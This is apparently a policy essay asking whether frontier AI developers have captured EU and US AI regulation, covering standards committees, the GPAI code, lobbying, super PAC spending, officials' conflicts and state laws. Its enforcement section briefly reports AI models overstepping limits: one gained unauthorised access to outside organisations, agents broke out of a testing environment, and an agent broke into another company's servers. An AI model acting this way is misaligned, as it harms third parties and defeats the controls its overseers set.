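The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, to reduce the system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how these standards are developed.

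1. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone with a stake in the matter from a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)
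4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the act, but only after the last step. If a standard requires certain tests for bias, a company that runs them doesn't have to show from scratch that the remaining bias is acceptable, and an authority that disagrees has to overcome the presumption. Companies may prove compliance another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk.

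In practice, "acceptable" may come to mean whatever the standard requires. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, makes this complaint in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). He says a company can "tick all the boxes", comply with the law and still do harm. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, concedes that standards tend to focus on a company's process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome.

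The original definition of state capture fits standards committees badly, because a firm's employee can help write the rule and no official has anything to sell until the Commission reviews the text. Regulatory capture fits better, and it is easier to test for in a standard than in a statute. Carpenter suggests using the enacted law as the measure of the public interest, which works well here because a critic can compare the standard with the act.

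### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other sites for people who said they belonged to the committee or who others said were involved. Of the 143 people it found, 54 came from corporations and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

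The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that most of the experts came from industry and defended this as natural for highly technical documents. It put the total at more than 200, so CEO had missed over a quarter of them. By February 2026 the Commission was giving a different picture, based on a questionnaire sent out in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which an ETUC representative chairs. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

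These counts may conflict less than they seem to, because the results depend heavily on how consultants are classified. Corporations alone make up only 38% of the campaigners' sample of 143 people, so if all 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would be 62%. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so it isn't clear whether they should count as industry. Both methods also have gaps, since a LinkedIn search misses members who don't advertise their role and a questionnaire misses those who don't answer. Even the Commission can't easily settle the matter, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

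The number of members is a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. The national delegations hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, though a head of delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed. The trade unions, consumer groups and other organisations that the EU accredits to represent society get public funding but no vote.

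Many of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and a campaign group chose which ones to print. The dispute over quality management is better documented, because the Commission has confirmed part of it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have internal procedures for keeping those systems compliant. An expert who worked on both the European and the international committees said that big American technology companies pushed to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet this requirement. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. It covers risks to the organisation, while the act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

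In October 2026 the Commission published the reference to a different standard, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management in high-risk AI. The companies didn't get the text they reportedly wanted, even with one of their employees as editor. But the argument had delayed work for more than a year, and some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected that this was the aim.

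Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the Ombudsman about secrecy. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that questions remained about the committee's unpublished minutes and membership. Her decision that November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

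The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't show what companies did inside the committee. But the review she describes is an obstacle to capture, as the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, some academics went further and proposed that the Commission issue its own specifications through a more open process when standards arrive late. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

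This is only indirect evidence about frontier developers. The Commission's 2025 request covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. The committee members whose employers Corporate Europe Observatory lists include people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. For the duties that apply to their models, these developers had more reason to care about the code of practice than about the standards.

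### The code for general-purpose models

Independent experts wrote the code, in working groups whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 submissions. But only the model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this arrangement in *Bias baked in* and discussed it again in *Coded for Privileged Access*.

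The providers would have to implement the code, so the chairs had good reason to ask them what was feasible, but the chairs could have asked with critics in the room. A developer that says a test would be impractical is harder to contradict when no outside evaluator is present. Still, the companies had less control here than in a standards committee, because the chairs decided what to write down.

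Some of the changes between drafts went in the companies' favour. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that providers would have to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. The final code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A narrower list means less work for developers, but people worried mainly about catastrophes might have preferred it too, and the drafts alone don't show whose argument prevailed.

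OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code went further than the act. Its refusal makes it harder to believe that the developers as a group dictated the text, though the consequences of refusing were fairly small, since a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act but can show compliance in another way.

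Energy use may be a case where the code requires less than the act. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes an inquiry into possible gaps between the two, including on reporting energy consumption. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Anjinho closed an inquiry on this subject in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the act's objectives on energy data. A gap between the act and the code would meet one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, but a critic would still need evidence that a developer sought it.

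The code itself needs interpreting. One of its commitments requires providers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, give those responsible adequate resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". A company could cite almost anything as evidence of a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) therefore analyses the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and includes a detailed checklist for providers. If the Commission issues similar guidance on other commitments, developers will have more chances to influence what the act requires without amending its text.

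### Promises made at the White House

The agreement that technology executives and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 goes furthest in leaving control to the companies, whose own boards carry out the audits. It has no enforcement stage for anyone to influence, and we can't tell from the list of signatories whether the companies or the administration's staff wrote the text.

The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) give some idea of what to expect. Companies agreed to test their models for misuse, among other things, and intended their promises to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues". Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to ones more powerful overall than the best the company already had, so a developer could release a weaker new model without applying that commitment to it.

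In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments of 2023. Scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. A low score might mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise but didn't say so publicly. Researchers could score compliance with the 2026 agreement in the same way, but because no public authority receives reports, they would depend on what the companies choose to publish.

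Voluntary promises can help block later laws or become the basis for them. A senator who doesn't want to vote for compulsory audits can point to the agreement and say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. But SB 53 turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty, and a future Congress could do the same with internal controls. If developers signed to avoid legislation, they risked having their promises written into law.

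### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the AI Act against their providers only since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

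The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it had questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these cases as the first test of the EU's AI rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. Cooperating informally therefore did not spare them a formal request.

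*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response. So far the Commission has only asked questions. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also point out that the act's most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify them.

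The letter's point about self-declarations shows how drafting can weaken enforcement in advance. If a developer writes its own safety framework, runs its own tests and reports the results, an official without independent evidence may have to accept them, even if the developer has no influence over that official.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers the summer's incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), probably because the act governs models that a provider places on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment. If the companies win this argument, they will escape enforcement because of how the legislature defined the act's scope, not because they won over the enforcers.

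In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Yet when Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. A wording choice in SB 53 may help explain this. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone falls outside the clause on reporting a loss of control. (The unfair-competition law also allows a claim based on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still matter to the case indirectly.)

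The California suit shows the limits of influencing AI legislation. No AI developer helped draft the general laws that Bonta is using, and nothing OpenAI gained in the negotiations over SB 53 would protect it from them. Federal preemption might not protect it either. The House draft of June 2026 would bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and a law that applies to every business in California arguably doesn't target AI development. A developer that wanted protection from such laws would need broader preemption or a limit on its liability.

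There is some evidence of attempts to soften enforcement, but none of officials overlooking a company's violations. Both the House draft and Trump's executive order could stop states from enforcing some of their AI laws. In Europe, the legislature has amended the AI Act, which will now take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). All of these measures change the rules or challenge their validity.

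OpenAI's offer to keep working with the California attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards is more ambiguous. Companies often settle such cases by promising to change how they operate, and a settlement here could become a model for other developers. OpenAI would then have helped write one rule while being punished under another. That could be good for the public if the terms were strict, and Bonta would have more bargaining power than a legislator usually does.

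### Preference or lack of opportunity?

Developers' influence so far appears mostly in the making of rules, perhaps because they prefer to act there. A company that shapes a definition or a threshold benefits every time someone applies the rule, but it has to start again when an official it has persuaded leaves. The attempts to soften enforcement through new legislation fit this explanation quite well.

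The other explanation is that there has been hardly any enforcement to influence. SB 53 and the AI Office's powers took effect only in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet. Before 2026, a developer that wanted to influence the enforcement of frontier AI rules would have had almost nobody to approach, so its lobbying would have looked just like that of a developer that cared only about drafting.

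The second explanation is safer for now because it accounts for the pattern without assuming anything about what developers want. The history of the railroads also suggests patience. The Interstate Commerce Commission was already five years old when Olney predicted that it would grow friendlier to the railroads, and frontier AI rules are too new to have gone through that process.

The two explanations imply different behaviour over the next few years. If developers prefer to influence drafting, they should respond to a large EU fine mainly by seeking amendments to the act or looser guidance on the code. They would challenge the fine openly in court, and their US lobbying would still centre on bills, above all on preemption. If they have only lacked the opportunity to influence enforcement, they should turn to the enforcers as enforcement grows. We would then expect more private meetings with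 AI Office staff, more job offers to its officials, more pressure on its budget and more AI money in elections for state attorney general.

New York should provide an early test once its new oversight office and the attorney general's AI unit start applying the RAISE Act. If developers focus on those officials and the officials become lenient, agency capture will be a better description than it is today, though state capture in the original sense will still not apply. If developers concentrate on getting Congress to override the act, the first explanation will look stronger. A lack of fines alone wouldn't show that the office had been captured, since the developers may have been obeying the law.

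## Is the influence hidden or bought?

The World Bank's 2000 book defined state capture as involving benefits to officials that are both illicit and non-transparent. But a donor can give secretly to a group that never pays an official, and a company can announce that it has hired an official. Whether developers hide their influence is therefore a separate question from whether anyone in government profits from it.

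### Lobbying, company by company

Federal lobbying is the easiest spending to trace, because companies have to report it every quarter.

| Company | April to June 2026 ($ million) | January to June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Google | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | 2.7 | about 5 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Amazon's comes from Quartz (2026). The half-year totals for the bottom four companies come from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The totals for Meta and Amazon are the sum of their second-quarter figures and the first-quarter figures in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

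*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports only $4.4 million for the same companies that quarter, so the two groups must be counting differently. Either count shows a clear rise, since none of the three had a federal lobbyist four years earlier.

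The filings also list topics and the offices contacted. Anthropic lobbied on topics including export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and military procurement, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. But the filings leave out what the lobbyists asked for, so a company that listed "AI safety standards" could have asked for strict standards or for none. Anthropic's published position is that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them and block dangerous models. Its lobbyists may well say the same in private, but nobody can confirm this from the filings.

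Rival companies sometimes use the same lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 people lobbying for six companies in the second quarter, and 31 of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

### Money for the midterms

Much larger sums went to groups that campaign on AI policy or spend on elections. OpenAI spent less than a tenth as much on lobbying in the first half of 2026 as its president and his wife gave to one super PAC. The Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in gifts from developers, executives and investors, most of which seems to have gone to two rival networks. Quartz reported a higher figure, at least $265 million in commitments from the AI industry, perhaps because it included promised money and more donors.

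Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on federal filings, that the super PAC's network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Andreessen Horowitz itself gave $50 million and the Brockmans $25 million. The group had said that the Brockmans would give another $25 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to, because the super PAC had become a distraction for them.

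How far this is OpenAI's money is disputed. Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI has stated that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the super PAC. Some employees criticised the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. "OpenAI-linked" is a fair description of Leading the Future, but it would be wrong to treat it as an arm of the company.

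The other network centres on Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving the group another $20 million, bringing its total contribution to $40 million. The same month, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei had given $1 million to a super PAC on that side.

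Anthropic made both gifts to Public First Action on condition that the group not use them to influence any candidate's election. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's research and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action has passed about $24 million to three allied super PACs, one for each party and one for both. It had raised enough from other donors to cover this, but it might have had less available for the super PACs if Anthropic hadn't paid for the rest of its work.

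Both networks have spent money on elections involving lawmakers who write AI laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53.

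Sledge says Leading the Future's approach follows that of a cryptocurrency super PAC, which built up a large fund and used it to punish candidates who wanted regulation. If a legislator softens a bill because she fears such a campaign, she has received nothing in return. Her case could still count as regulatory capture, but not as state capture in the original sense, which requires the official to gain something.

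Other channels are smaller or less well documented. Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own super PACs in 2025, according to Issue One (2025). Anthropic set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates but depends on voluntary employee contributions, capped at $5,000 per employee a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). Sam Altman gave $1 million to President Trump's inaugural committee. The Campaign Legal Center says AI companies joined other industries in giving the committee millions, which it calls an invitation to "corporate bribery".

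### What stays out of the records

Leading the Future has to name its donors because it is a super PAC, but Public First Action doesn't because it is a "social welfare" nonprofit. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that at the time, so about $60 million came from donors the group doesn't have to name. The side that wants more transparency from developers is therefore less open about its own money, which is awkward for Anthropic, though the company announced its own gifts.

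Leading the Future's network is less open about how it spends money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network's two affiliates had paid more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies for advertising and consulting, among other things. American Mission, which backs Republicans, used one such company, and Think Big, which backs Democrats, used another. In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that this breaks the rule that a committee must disclose whom it pays. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission, which would decide the matter, had too few members in October to act on complaints.

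Voters may not realise that an advertisement has anything to do with AI. Koltai, who looked at more than 300 online video campaigns, describes one that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA". Leading the Future's money paid for both, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's affiliates did much the same. Voters can usually trace the money by looking up the sponsor, but they have little reason to do so when the advertisement doesn't mention AI.

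The best-documented case of access to people who draft federal law is a May 2026 trip to Austin, Texas. The ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides there for three days of tours, dinners and meetings with executives of companies such as Dell, Google and Nvidia. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) lists among the attendees senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released their draft preemption bill, which the trade association praised.

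The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence that the trip changed the bill. The draft ran to 269 pages, so most of it had probably been written before anyone flew to Austin. The bill would also require large developers to undergo independent safety audits twice a year, whereas the association and its members have lobbied for voluntary safety standards. The trip was not secret either. The sponsor posted a photograph of the aides on X, and House rules let aides accept such trips if the ethics committee approves them beforehand and the aides report them afterwards. But nobody has to report what executives said over dinner.

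Suggested wording for a law is even harder to trace. Issue One alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to add a clause to a child-safety bill that would have given the industry complete immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a hostile account by a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, makes similar claims about the White House. It cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen Horowitz influenced the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and a former official's claim that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal. If these accounts are right, the most important influence was also the best hidden. But they depend on people's recollections, and a former official may exaggerate a lobbyist's power.

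Some lobbyists are open about their aims. Lehane has told the press that if Congress doesn't override state laws, OpenAI should support similar laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would then amount to a national standard. He calls this "reverse federalism". Revolving Door Project describes it as a plan to water down state bills. Because Lehane has announced the strategy, legislators can at least prepare for it.

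Companies also fund research, which specialists interviewed by Wei and colleagues often named as a channel of influence. Academic papers usually acknowledge their funders, so the link is rarely secret, but nobody keeps a central register of this funding. A legislator who hears from a professor may not know that a developer paid for the computing power behind the study.

### Officials who stand to gain

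David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, is the main case of an official whose own wealth might depend on AI policy. He co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and oversaw its policy framework of March 2026. Revolving Door Project says the two documents moved preemption to the centre of the national debate. Sacks now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, where, by Revolving Door Project's count, 12 of the 13 members are executives or investors with significant stakes in AI.

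In November 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Sacks had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, many of which his policies could help. Federal criminal law forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if it judges the interest too small to affect their work. The White House gave Sacks one such waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The newspaper noted that his filings didn't give the remaining value of his stakes, so outsiders couldn't work out how much he might gain.

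Sacks dismissed the report as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him to sell some kinds of AI investment but not others, and that the job had cost him money. Revolving Door Project also points out that he stayed in his temporary post for well over 130 days, but the law limits such posts to 130 days of work in a year, so the length of his appointment doesn't show that he broke it.

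Even if Sacks did profit, his case differs from the World Bank's examples, in which officials received something from a firm that wanted a rule. Sacks already owned his stakes, and no one has shown that a company gave him anything in return for a policy. It would also be odd if OpenAI or Anthropic had captured him, since he has accused both of trying to form a cartel. His case is closer to that of Fiebelkorn's Egyptian steel tycoon, who held public office and private interests at once.

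A job after public office is a more direct benefit, because a company provides it. Matt Clifford, who shaped Britain's AI strategy under Rishi Sunak, joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) calls such moves a "soft" corruption of public life. Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft. In the United States, Dean Ball advised the Trump administration on AI policy and later joined OpenAI.

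Clifford first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, and to step aside only from matters involving Anthropic. After critics objected, he said he would leave, but would stay for up to six months as interim chair. He said that he didn't want his new role to become a distraction and that no one had asked him to resign. Darling worries that Clifford could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

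For those months, an Anthropic executive openly holds a public post. But ARIA funds research and doesn't write AI rules, so the overlap could at most distort how an existing programme works. Clifford's earlier work on strategy is more relevant to capture. To show that his Anthropic job was a bribe, someone would need evidence that the company offered it, or hinted at it, while he was still shaping policy, and that he gave the company something in return. No such evidence is public. Anthropic might have hired him simply because he knows a great deal about AI and government.

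The prospect of a job with a developer can influence officials even if neither side mentions it, because an official who hopes to work there one day has a reason to avoid annoying the company. Hellman and Kaufmann proposed waiting periods for this reason. A waiting period makes the future job worth less to the official and doesn't require anyone to prove a bargain.

### Which definition fits

| Item | Disclosed? | Legal? | Does an official gain personally? |
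|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying | Sums, topics and offices contacted, but not requests | Yes | No |
| Gifts to Leading the Future | Yes | Yes | No payment, though candidates may win office |
| Gifts to Public First Action | Anthropic's are; other donors can stay secret | Yes | No payment, though candidates may win office |
| Payments through Delaware companies | Only in part | Disputed | No sign of it |
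| Gifts to the inaugural committee | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| The aides' trip to Austin | Yes, but not the conversations | Apparently | Travel, meals and lodging |
| Private drafting suggestions | Rarely | Yes | No evidence of it |
| Funded research | Usually, in the papers | Yes | No |
| Sacks's investments | In part; their value is unclear | He had waivers | Possibly |
| Officials' jobs with developers | The job is, earlier talks usually aren't | Yes, unless part of a bargain | Yes |

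On the public evidence, none of these items meets the 2000 definition. The aides on the Austin trip received a benefit while their offices were working on a law, but the benefit was small, reported and within the rules. Clifford received a valuable benefit from a developer, but no one has connected it to a rule. Sacks worked on the policies and may have profited from them, but no firm is known to have paid him. The Delaware payments are the most likely to be illegal, but the money apparently went to advertisers and consultants.

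New evidence could quickly change the case for the 2000 definition. A message from a developer promising an official a job in exchange for a clause would probably be enough, as would a secret payment to an aide drafting a bill. Both would be serious crimes that the people involved would try to hide, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule them out. But without such evidence, anyone who now accuses a frontier developer of state capture in the original sense is guessing.

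Several of these cases could meet the wider definitions. The World Bank's 2017 version requires only that private actors use their power to shape policy in their own narrow interest. If Andreessen Horowitz did help write the order against state AI laws, that would be a strong candidate, since the firm owns stakes in more than 100 AI companies. Its gifts to Leading the Future and Meta's alleged immunity clause are other strong candidates. Sacks fits the wider definitions better than the original one because the wider ones include officials who serve themselves. Hiring former officials could also count if it became a regular way of winning officials' favour.

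Anthropic's $40 million gift is harder to classify. The company wants the government to inspect and fine AI developers, including Anthropic, which doesn't look like a narrow interest. It could still be one if the rules would cost rivals more than they cost Anthropic. A critic would have to show this for a particular rule, and the size of the gift isn't evidence of it.

Some of the activity meets neither definition. When OpenAI's staff pool their own money to oppose a super PAC that their company's president funds, or Anthropic's lobbyists report a meeting about export controls, they are using what the original typology called influence. Election advertisements that never mention AI may mislead voters, and a super PAC that conceals its suppliers may break election law, but neither is the same as capturing the government.

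## Do developers reliably get the laws they want?

The Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's money dominates the debate over its own rules, corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". If this were true of frontier developers, their public requests would predict the law fairly well. We can check by comparing what each developer asked for with what it got, including the cases where it lost.

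Developers who often fail to get the laws they want could still be guilty of state capture in the original sense, since a failed bribe counts. Their success rate matters more for regulatory capture, because Carpenter and Moss require policy to have moved towards the industry.

### California and New York

Developers that wanted lighter rules had their clearest victory when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic had asked for changes in July 2024, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, made several of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue a careless developer before any harm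 had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller specialised systems might be dangerous too (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

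We can't tell from the veto how much the companies' lobbying mattered. A governor who wants to keep an industry in his state has a reason to consider its interests even if it doesn't lobby. Some academics also opposed the bill, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom then asked to help work out a replacement. Her group's report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its advice.

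Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic endorsed it a few days before the legislature passed it. OpenAI didn't oppose it outright, but Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes only a small part of what he asked for. It allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but a developer can't use the European code to avoid its other duties.

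Trade groups whose members include Google and Meta opposed SB 53. They couldn't stop it, but before the final vote the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law a positive step, perhaps because it had expected something more like SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by large majorities in both chambers. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill, and she proposed replacing much of its text with California's.

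In a compromise that December, Hochul signed the bill and the legislature agreed to pass her amendments the following year. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new oversight office. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but repeated that they would prefer a federal law.

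New York's law left the companies worse off than they were in June 2025, when the state had no such law, but better off than the bill the legislature had passed would have left them. The amendments to that bill are better evidence of statutory capture than anything in SB 53, because an earlier draft exists and the biggest changes favor developers. But Hochul had an ordinary reason to want the same rules as California, and a critic would still have to show that the changes left the public worse off.

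### Three attempts to override the states

Developers that dislike state laws have asked the federal government to override them, so far with little success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had already asked the Trump administration for relief from state rules, and Google, Meta and other large technology companies reportedly lobbied for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York Times* as too blunt. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

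Supporters in the Senate tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to the shorter version and then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the measure was clearly lost, its supporters had no reason to go on record defending it.

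House leaders tried again in the autumn with the annual defence bill and gave up in early December. President Trump signed his executive order on December 11. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each of the administration's moves. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

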